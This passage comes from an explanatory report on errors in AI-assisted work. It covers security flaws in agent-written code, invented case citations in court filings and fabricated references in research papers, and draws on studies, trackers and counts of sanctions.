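| Veracode, October 2026 | Complete one function | Average of 18 models | Not part of the score | 62% passed the scanner | Unknown |

A combined score can be low because the code is insecure or because it does not work. DualGauge gives no example of the expected program interface, and in 14 of 15 functional failures that Patir and colleagues examined, the calculation was sound but the output had the wrong form. The combined score also depends on the software around the model. With the same GPT-5.4 model, the agent OpenHands scored 9.5% in Python, compared with 24.3% for Codex.

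The choice of tasks probably matters most. Every task in SusVibes is based on code that a human programmer once wrote with a vulnerability. By design, the original human code would pass all the functional tests and fail the security tests, for a combined score of zero. A score of 25% on such tasks therefore does not show that agents are less secure than people. Wu and colleagues made their set of tasks even harder by favoring vulnerabilities whose fixes involved more code and larger projects.

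For the same reason, these rates overstate how often ordinary code is vulnerable. Suppose a project has 1,000 functions, of which 20 handle something an attacker could exploit. If an agent makes 15 of those 20 vulnerable, that is 1.5% of the project's functions, but a benchmark made only from the 20 would show a failure rate of 75%. The 15 vulnerabilities could still be disastrous, since an attacker may need only one.

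Studies of ordinary projects find much lower rates. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files that developers had labeled as AI-written. A scanner found at least one weakness in 12.1% of them. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that had drawn no comments and found that 98.53% caused no net change in a project's number of vulnerabilities, though some of these may have fixed one flaw and introduced another.

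*SWE-chat* (2026) also measured the rate for code written by people alone. The study scanned the changed files before and after each commit in real users' projects and counted the new findings. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents worked together and 0.12 when people wrote the code alone. At the vibe-coding rate, about one in 14 additions of 155 lines would produce a finding, which is far below the failure rates on the benchmarks.

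Scanners miss many flaws that a real attack would expose, so the true rates could be higher, but some of the flaws they report will be false alarms. People may also vibe-code the projects where they care least about security. Even so, *SWE-chat* has the most relevant comparison with human work, and its results suggest that an agent's code is riskier when people take little part in writing it.

### Experiments with people

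In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting text and writing to a database. Of these, 33 could use an assistant based on a 2022 OpenAI model. They wrote less secure code than the 14 who worked without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Among people with the assistant, those who trusted it less and put more effort into wording their requests produced fewer vulnerabilities.

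*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) found that AI assistance did little harm to security. In the study, 58 students programmed a shopping list in C, a language where memory errors are easy to make. Students with an AI assistant made critical security mistakes at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2024) ran a study of GitHub Copilot with 25 participants and found that solutions to the harder problems were more secure with AI, while security on the easier problem did not differ.

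These experiments were small and used different tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The assistants they tested are now obsolete, and participants wrote much of the code themselves. The misplaced confidence that Perry and colleagues found may persist with newer tools. Developers in METR's study were similarly overconfident about how much time AI saved them. Misplaced confidence in security would matter more with agents, because a person who believes the code is secure has little reason to read thousands of lines of it.

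### Tracing published vulnerabilities back to AI

Vulnerabilities in released software are direct evidence of errors that got past every check. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker of vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. It scans public security advisories, which describe known vulnerabilities and often link to a fix. It then uses the affected software's version history to find the commit that last changed the lines the fix replaced. If that commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author label or a bot's email address, an AI model checks whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

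The tracker found 6 vulnerabilities in AI-generated code published in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives a total of 74, including about 18 from 2025. The tracker's list, which runs to March 24, 2026, has 78.

The true number is almost certainly higher, because the method cannot detect AI-written code without a signature and works only when a fix is public. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories that the tracker had scanned had a public fix. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, is quoted in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* giving the example of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be heavily vibe-coded, but the team could confirm AI's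 role in only about 20 of them. Based on projects like this, Zhao estimated that the real total was five to ten times the confirmed one, or roughly 400 to 800, but the estimate depends on how typical those projects are.

The count rose almost sixfold between January and March, but it does not give a vulnerability rate, because nobody knows how much AI-written code was in use in either month. The advisories without an AI signature are not a baseline for human-written code either, since some of them come from AI-written code. The tracker may also include a few false matches, because the AI model that makes the final check can be wrong.

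Later increases will be even harder to interpret because people are now finding many more vulnerabilities of every kind. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities published by notable organizations in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. The July figure was about five times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the wider rise in published vulnerabilities to closer examination of open-source projects that few people had checked before. Many of the flaws may therefore be in old code that people wrote.

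### AI that finds and repairs flaws

AI tools do some of the searching for security flaws. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that the security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery. VulnCheck confirmed attacks using 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. Finding a flaw helps only if somebody fixes it before attackers use it, and the time to do so is shrinking. For half of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, the first confirmed attack now comes within 80 days of publication, down from 120 days a year earlier.

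AI can also produce more reports than people can usefully check. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software, produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published vulnerabilities. The rest may include real flaws that organizations fixed privately or have not yet dealt with. In NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos said that AI tools had done better than expected at finding and patching complex vulnerabilities, but he called many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk".

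Mathematical proof offers stronger assurance than a search for flaws, because it can cover every input within stated limits. A computer can check such a proof step by step, so if an AI model writes one, nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. Human experts can take years to write these proofs, and those for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

A proof covers only the property someone specified. To prove that a program protects private data, someone must first specify which data is private and who may see it, and agents rarely work that out on their own.

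## Fabricated citations in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Since 2023, courts have found a growing number of filings that cite decisions an AI tool invented. Like vulnerabilities in released software, these are errors that the people responsible for the work failed to catch.

### How a language model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. From the legal documents in its training data, it learns that a citation usually follows a statement of law, and what a citation looks like. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give this example of a false one:

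*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)

The numbers point to page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, a published series of court decisions. The part in parentheses gives the court and the year. It all looks right, but that page belongs to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

A model will usually cite a famous case correctly because the case and its citation appear together often in the training data. The data may contain little or nothing about an obscure case, and the model can then produce a realistic detail that is wrong, as Magesh, Surani and colleagues explain in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). The name, volume and page may each be plausible, but nothing in the process ensures that they belong to the same decision, or to any real one.

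Some legal research tools search a database first and give the model the documents they find. The model then has real text to work from, although it can still misread that text.

### From the draft to the judge

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The plaintiff's lawyers had limited access to federal decisions through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

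In most later cases, too, someone drafts a document with AI and files it without looking up the citations, often for lack of time. The opposing lawyers have the first chance to notice. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which opposing counsel found six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. The lawyer responsible then cited more nonexistent cases, and the appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations.

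One lawyer argued that 90% of the citations in a brief were accurate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* points out that a mostly accurate brief is harder to check, because a reader who finds that the first few citations are real may trust the rest.

Opposing lawyers can miss fake citations too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California court imposed a sanction of about $10,000 for a brief with invented citations, but refused to award the other side its legal fees because that side's lawyers should have caught the errors. Courts also have little time to check citations. A federal judge in Texas wrote that there were "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

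Some people may cite fabricated cases without setting out to use AI. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during a web search.

### What the main database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris business school, has collected court decisions about such errors in a database since April 2025. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Each entry is one decision, which may concern one false citation or dozens.

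The database had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About two-thirds are from the United States, where court records are easier to search. The table gives the US decisions by year. The totals and the 2026 number of lawyers come from *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026). The numbers of lawyers for earlier years come from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and did its own count from the database's downloadable file.

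| Year | US decisions | Of which involved lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026, to July 27 | 668 | 256 |

By October 12, 361 decisions in 2026 had involved lawyers. Over the whole period, lawyers account for about 39% of US entries and people representing themselves for 59%. For Britain, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 18% of entries to lawyers and 64% to people representing themselves, with the rest mixed or unclear. That collection also includes suspected cases.

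Other counts are lower than Charlotin's but similar in size. In early June 2026, when his database had 1,058 US cases, the commercial research service Lexis had put warnings about invented citations on 889 decisions and its competitor Westlaw on 797, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Charlotin also records the kind of error. Of 50 decisions dated January 9 to 23, 2026, 47 involved invented material, usually a nonexistent case. Ten involved false quotations, and 17 involved a real source that the filing misdescribed. The counts overlap because many filings contained several kinds of error. Every filing that misdescribed a real source also contained an invented source or a false quotation, either of which could have prompted somebody to check the rest.

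### Which lawyers get caught

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025. Half of the 129 law firms and other offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

Pfefferkorn suggests that small practices have less time and support for checking. They may also have poorer access to research databases, as the lawyers in *Mata* did. But the analysis doesn't compare small firms' share of these cases with their share of all court filings, so it can't show how much more often they make such errors. Large firms may use AI just as carelessly but have more people to catch the mistakes before filing. They still miss some, since the sample includes two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

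Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool, and ChatGPT was involved in 18 of those. In Vaquill's later count of 587 US decisions involving lawyers, most also did not identify the tool, and ChatGPT was again named most often. Between 30 and 40 of the decisions named a product sold specifically to lawyers, so lawyers who pay for a legal tool still need to check its citations.

### Why the counts are not error rates

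Clio estimates that people have filed about 40 million US court cases since January 2023, with roughly 200 million filings in them. At the time of its estimate, Charlotin had recorded about 955 US cases with AI errors, or about one in 42,000. Clio sells legal AI tools and so has an interest in making the problem look rare, but it acknowledges that this rate is too low because it leaves out errors that nobody caught and includes filings that people wrote without AI. Charlotin has also concluded that there are not that many such cases, all things considered.

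Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, but the number is surely growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Part of the rise in recorded errors must come from more people using AI.

Closer attention may explain another part of the increase. Judges and lawyers now know to look for fake citations, and Charlotin finds some cases through tips from readers. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) questions this explanation. The database grew from 149 cases to 690 between June and December 2025, and the article argues that better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But the database lists court decisions, and a judge who overlooked a fake citation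 in 2023 wrote no decision about it, so someone would have to go back through closed cases to find it.

Courts missed at least one error in the database. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas judge warned a man representing himself but did not establish whether his brief contained anything invented. Charlotin ran the brief through a checking program he had developed, which identified at least two invented items and several misdescriptions.

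### Real cases that do not support the argument

A nonexistent case is the easiest error to find. Hicks describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones. The tool only establishes that a case exists, so somebody still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

AI tools also misstate what real cases decided, which is harder to notice than a fabricated citation. Magesh and colleagues asked a Westlaw research tool about people who obtain loans by fraud. It answered that a lender who receives the property securing the loan has had part of the money returned, and cited *Robers v. United States*, a real case in which the Supreme Court decided the opposite.

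Lawyers can also leave the underlying error in place when they correct a filing. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI could do this checking. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They also added AI-written summaries of real decisions, most of which were wrong. An agent using GPT-5 found 84% of the errors. It found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed cases, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering.

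GPT-5 raised many false alarms, and only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Code with the newer Claude Opus 4.8 was correct in 76% of its flags, but found only 63% of the errors. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer. Many false alarms arose because a real case was missing from the free database. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of the citations to these missing cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66%.

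The agents also found more than ten citation mistakes that the original lawyers had made without AI, but these were typing errors. Liu and colleagues mention a made-up citation in a 2009 filing but describe such citations as rare before language models.

### How often the tools are wrong

Controlled tests can measure how often a model produces false citations, which the database cannot. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations in the results. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The rate was around 25% for early models based on GPT-3.5 and 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

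Even low rates add up over a long document. If a brief has 20 citations and each has a 1.23% chance of being false, there is a 22% chance that at least one is. At 6.57%, the chance is 74%. This assumes the errors are independent, but they probably cluster, which would leave more briefs with none. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

Magesh and colleagues tested specialized legal tools between March and May 2024 with just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as wrong if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, so their error rates are not rates of invented cases. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered about 33% of the questions wrongly, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each answered more than 17% wrongly. All three did better than GPT-4 without a database. LexisNexis had advertised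 "hallucination-free" linked citations, which could be true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents.

The tools also differed in how often they answered, which the average does not show. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer, or none, to 62% of the questions. More than four in ten of its complete answers must therefore have been wrong. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Some of the questions were deliberately difficult, and no lawyers answered them for comparison. The companies have replaced or updated these tools since 2024, so the percentages should not be applied to current products.

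A randomized trial provides a human baseline. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) assigned law students to complete legal tasks with Vincent AI (a research tool that searches a legal database), with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. The sample was 127 students, according to Empirical Economics of AI's *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*. Both tools, which date from 2024, improved the quality of the work and raised productivity on five of the six tasks by 50% to 130%.

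Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations (false or invented material), so the trial offers some evidence that a tool connected to a legal database can speed up work without adding false material. Schwarcz and colleagues do not report the same for o1-preview, which improved the depth of the students' analysis, and they suggest combining the two tools' strengths. The companies behind both tools gave the participants free access but did not fund the study.

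### Errors in the courts' own orders

Judges' staff use AI too. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. Neals's opinion included quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and Wingate's order named parties who were not in the case. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, the judges said that an intern had used ChatGPT on the New Jersey opinion and a law clerk had used Perplexity on the Mississippi order. Each court had issued the draft before the usual review.

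Langham counts four US entries attributed to judges in 2025 and four more in 2026, through late July. Judges' errors are rare in the database but potentially more harmful than lawyers' errors, because a court order binds the parties and other courts may rely on it. The usual check on citations is also weaker, since lawyers have to tell a judge that the judge's own citations are wrong.

A court can spread a fake case even while condemning it. Judge Castel attached one of the invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the *Mata* decision, with a warning not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text into their databases, with links to other fake cases. Within days, both services replaced the text with an image that nobody could search or link to. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, to describe the danger of invented cases.

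### Sanctions and the recent fall

Most courts respond mildly. Of the 50 decisions from January 2026, 21 included a warning, and five imposed a fine or ordered someone to pay costs. Vaquill found a median payment of $3,000 among US decisions that involved lawyers and recorded a payment. The largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

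In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months, and said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they first corrected their filing. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win their cases because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

A smaller share of US cases ended in penalties in 2026 than in 2025, although Langham describes growing enforcement. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases in 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 by late July 2026 (9%). Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 11% to 3% of cases. Some of the 2026 cases were probably still open, so the difference may shrink.

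The number of new cases has recently started to fall. According to Robert, the database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the first part of the fourth. The latest figures will rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23 but has only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. There can be a long delay before a case is added. The database had 690 cases in mid-December 2025, but by November 2026 it had about 940 from before 2026.

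If the fall continues after these additions, it will be a considerable improvement, because AI use has kept growing. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. The results for GPT-5.1 do not show steady improvement, but that model dates from late 2025, and newer ones may invent fewer cases. Sanctions may also have helped, but they cannot have been enough alone, since recorded cases multiplied for more than two years after the *Mata* fine.

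The errors may also be getting harder to find. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026). If AI tools increasingly misquote or misrepresent real cases, fewer of the errors will be recorded in the database, even if just as many reach the courts.

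## Fabricated references in research papers

Language models invent references to research papers, as they do court cases, and some authors publish these references without looking them up. In court, the opposing lawyers gain by exposing a false citation, but a paper's reviewers have no comparable motive. However, reference lists are easier to study than court filings, because many papers are public and a program can check millions of references.

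*GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 AI models for references, and every model invented some of them, at rates from 14% to 95%. Most counts of published papers put the rate below 1%, probably because authors find many references themselves and discard some of the false ones.

### How a program checks a reference

The program extracts the reference list from the paper and splits each entry into title, authors, journal or conference, year and identifier. The identifier is usually a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) or a number from arXiv (a website where researchers post papers before formal publication). The program then looks for the title in databases of published work.

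Titles often differ slightly between sources, so the program measures how similar they are. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, used this formula:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one title into the other ÷ length of the longer title)

An edit adds, removes or replaces one character, and a similarity of 0.9 or more counted as a match. One wrong letter in an 86-character title gives a similarity of 0.99, so the title still matches. But one database had cut off the title "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural language generation tasks" after "natural". Restoring the missing 26 characters takes 26 edits, so the similarity is only 0.70. The check would therefore flag a reference copied from that database, although the paper exists.

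Programs that check references compare the authors and look up the identifier as well as the title, because a model can attach a real title to the wrong authors. One paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, credited a real article to "John Doe and Jane Smith" and gave an arXiv number that belongs to a different article. The checker in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) flagged 94 of 100 known fabrications, mostly because the authors did not match. Its developers did not test how many genuine references it would flag.

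If the databases have no match, the program searches the web, and a person checks whatever is left. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), *Nature*'s news team did the checking by hand. They tried the link or DOI, then searched the web, then looked through the archive of the journal that had supposedly published the work. They called a reference invalid only if all three steps failed.

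### Telling mistakes from inventions

Most of the references that programs flag as possible fabrications are real. Sakai and colleagues extracted about 742,000 references from papers at three language technology conferences, and their program flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers. Checking by hand confirmed a fabricated reference in only 295 of those papers. Fabrications turned up in about 5% of papers with one flagged reference and 77% of papers with four or more, since scanning errors seldom affect several references in the same paper.

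False alarms have many other causes. Authors may cite an unpublished manuscript, a preprint whose title later changed, or a regional journal that is missing from the databases. They may also translate a foreign title into English.

Even a good checker produces mostly false alarms when fabrications are rare. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports a test of the program CiteAudit on references from real papers. CiteAudit caught all 467 fabricated references and wrongly flagged 100 of 2,889 genuine ones, or 3.5%. If 50 of 10,000 references were fabricated, a program with the same error rates would flag all 50 and about 344 genuine ones, so only 13% of its flags would be correct.

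In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPTZero's checker each flagged nearly half of the genuine references. CiteAudit's developers ran the test, comparing their own program with its competitors. GPTZero says its checker is more than 99% accurate.

Researchers who confirm that a reference is wrong still have to decide whether it was an ordinary mistake. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counted only nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists, and ignored wrong years, wrong conferences and small variations in names.

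Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated fabrication from the overall share of unmatched references instead of judging each reference. They tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, then compared the share without a match before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Ordinary errors and obscure sources had always left some references unmatched, but before 2023 the unmatched share was steady at less than 0.5% on arXiv, and less than 0.2% on the biology preprint site bioRxiv and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. The study treated the increase since then as fabrication.

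By August 2025, the increase was 0.39 percentage points on arXiv, 0.21 on bioRxiv, 0.27 in PubMed Central and 1.91 on SSRN, a site for social science papers. Zhao and colleagues projected 146,932 fabricated references across the four collections for 2025. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate this figure. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues had students look up 100 unmatched references from each collection by hand, and the share they judged fabricated broadly agreed with the estimates.

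### The main counts

In the best-known count, GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and listed 100 fabricated references that its staff had confirmed (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). GPTZero gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified the 100 references and put the number of affected papers at 53. GPTZero has an interest in finding fabrications, but it published each reference with the reason for rejecting it, so anyone can check the list.

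Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a much larger audit in *The Lancet*. They used an AI system to check the references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. The table lists these counts alongside others that used different definitions.

| Count | Papers checked | What made a paper count | Papers affected |
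|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | At least one fabrication confirmed by staff, including real titles with false authors | 53 (1.1%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024–2025 | At least one reference with no such paper, or with two or more main details wrong | 295 (1.7%) |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | At least two references that probably do not exist or have badly wrong authors | About 5% |
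| Naddaf and Quill | Over 4,000 from five large publishers, 2025 | At least one reference that hand searches could not find | 65 (1.6%) |
| Topaz and colleagues | About 2.5 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | At least one reference that the AI system judged fabricated | 2,810 (0.1%) |

All the studies that compare years found a steep rise. In the papers that Sakai and colleagues checked, the share with a fabricated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. More than half of the 295 affected papers came from one conference, EMNLP 2025, where the share was 3.7%. The biomedical audit found fabricated references in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one of every 458 in 2025 and one of every 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

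The timing is the same in computing education, a small field. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked papers in this field and found that most of the suspicious references were ordinary errors or harmless variations, but 30 were fabricated. These came from 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026.

*Nature*'s journalists estimated that more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference, assuming that the rate in their sample, 65 in about 4,000, holds for all scholarly publishing. This estimate could easily be too low. The journalists hand-checked only the 100 publications that a commercial checker from the company Grounded AI had ranked as most suspicious, and several hundred others also showed some risk. They also sampled only large publishers, which have more resources for checking references than small ones.

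Two studies of biomedical papers in the freely accessible part of PubMed Central produced very different figures for fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 over more than three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 for August 2025 alone. One reason for the difference is that Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and an invented reference may well lack one. They also estimated how many of their detections were correct, but not how many fabrications they missed. Zhao and colleagues extrapolated to the whole collection from a 10% sample, and their figure could include real works whose titles an AI tool had garbled. The audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* is therefore better evidence that the rate is rising than of how high it is.

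### Why the NeurIPS counts differ

Russinovich and colleagues report two or more fabricated references in 5% of NeurIPS papers, almost five times the 1.1% that GPTZero reports with at least one. The gap would be wider if both counted papers with a single fabrication.

GPTZero's figure is a minimum. The company published only 100 of the hundreds of fabricated references it said it had found, and it scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. Russinovich and colleagues tried to count every case with an automated program. They describe the results as "likely" fabrications, and some may be genuine references that the program could not find.

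The definitions probably matter less, since both counts include real papers with false authors, but the two teams may have used different criteria for deciding whether an author list was careless or fabricated. Naddaf and Quill cite another analysis of four computer science conferences from 2025, in which 2% to 6% of papers had references with reworded titles or references to works that nobody could trace. Those rates are closer to 5%, though rewording a title is a lesser fault than inventing a paper.

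### From references to papers

As with citations in court briefs, a low rate per reference can still affect many papers. Suppose that 0.5% of references are fabricated and that a paper has 50 references. If each reference is fabricated independently of the others, the chance that the paper has at least one is:

1 − 0.995^50 = 0.22

So 22% of papers would contain a fabricated reference. This estimate is far above most of the counts, partly because fabrications cluster in the same papers. An author who pastes in one reference from a chatbot without looking it up will probably do so again, while another author may never use a chatbot for references.

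A thousand such papers would have 50,000 references, including 250 fabricated ones. The fabricated references would appear in about 222 papers if they occurred independently, but in only 50 papers, or 5%, if every careless paper had five.

Fabricated references are only mildly clustered in particular papers. Ansari found that 92% of the affected NeurIPS papers had one or two of the listed fabrications, and the other 8% had between four and 13. Zhao and colleagues found that the growth in unmatched references came mainly from papers in which at most a tenth of the references were unmatched. A conference therefore can't solve the problem by removing the few papers with many fabricated references.

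### What reviewers look at

NeurIPS told its reviewers in 2025 to flag invented references. At least three reviewers read each paper, but one that gave an author's name as "Firstname Lastname" still got through. GPTZero reported that some papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference, had fabricated references and average reviewer ratings of 8 out of 10.

These cases show that reviewers miss some fabricated references, but not what share, because the cases exclude those that reviewers caught. Zhao and colleagues came closer to measuring that share by following 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals. They estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions, which means authors, reviewers and editors together had removed only about 15%.

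That figure covers only accepted papers. Journals also keep out fabricated references when they reject papers, often for other reasons. Grounded AI told *Nature* that its checker flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. The two findings are compatible if journals reject many careless papers but seldom correct the references in those they accept. But the company's figure comes from trials for publishers considering its product, and those publishers may have chosen journals where they already suspected a problem.

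Reviewers have little time to look up 50 references, and many of the cited works are outside their specialty. Reviewers may also assume that the authors have already checked the references. In *GhostCite*'s survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% said they copied reference data into their papers without checking it. When they came across a suspicious reference, 44.4% took no action.

### Whether a false reference discredits a paper

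The NeurIPS board argued that false references do not necessarily invalidate the papers that contain them. In its reply to GPTZero, the board gave the example of an author who partly describes a real source, which they may have read, and asks an AI tool to format the reference. The tool then gets the details wrong (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*).

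If this were the usual cause, most of the false references should resemble a real work. Ansari's classification allows a rough test. Of the 100 references, 27 mixed real and false details, which fits the board's explanation, but 66 had nothing in common with any real publication, which does not fit it well. The test is not decisive, because Ansari classified the references working alone and relied on GPTZero's notes, and a badly garbled reference can look like a complete invention.

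A false reference does not prove that a paper's authors used AI, because they may have copied it from another source. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar, a search engine that many researchers copy references from. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fabrications to an earlier preprint with the same false entry. As such entries spread, a program that checks references by searching for their titles may wrongly accept false ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore required at least three mentions before they accepted a title that Google Scholar listed only because other papers had cited it.

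Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who investigates fabricated papers, takes a harder view than the NeurIPS board. He told *Nature* that a paper with invented references is "like a plane flying with inexistent bolts". An invented source in an introduction may support nothing important, but in a review article the cited studies are the data, so inventing them amounts to inventing results. The ethicists Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik argue that such cases should count as research misconduct. Topaz and colleagues found one biomedical paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fake.

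Some evidence suggests that false references accompany other faults. The rate of fabricated references was 4.5 times as high in submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. But arXiv's automated screening looks for unusual reference lists, so the references may have contributed to some of the rejections. Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, told *Nature* that invented references more often reflect broader problems with a paper than an isolated error, such as one introduced by a translation tool.

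None of these counts measured whether the papers' results were wrong. A fabricated reference is good evidence that the authors did not check that source, and a reason to examine the rest of the paper more closely, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an experiment worked.

### Checks before publication

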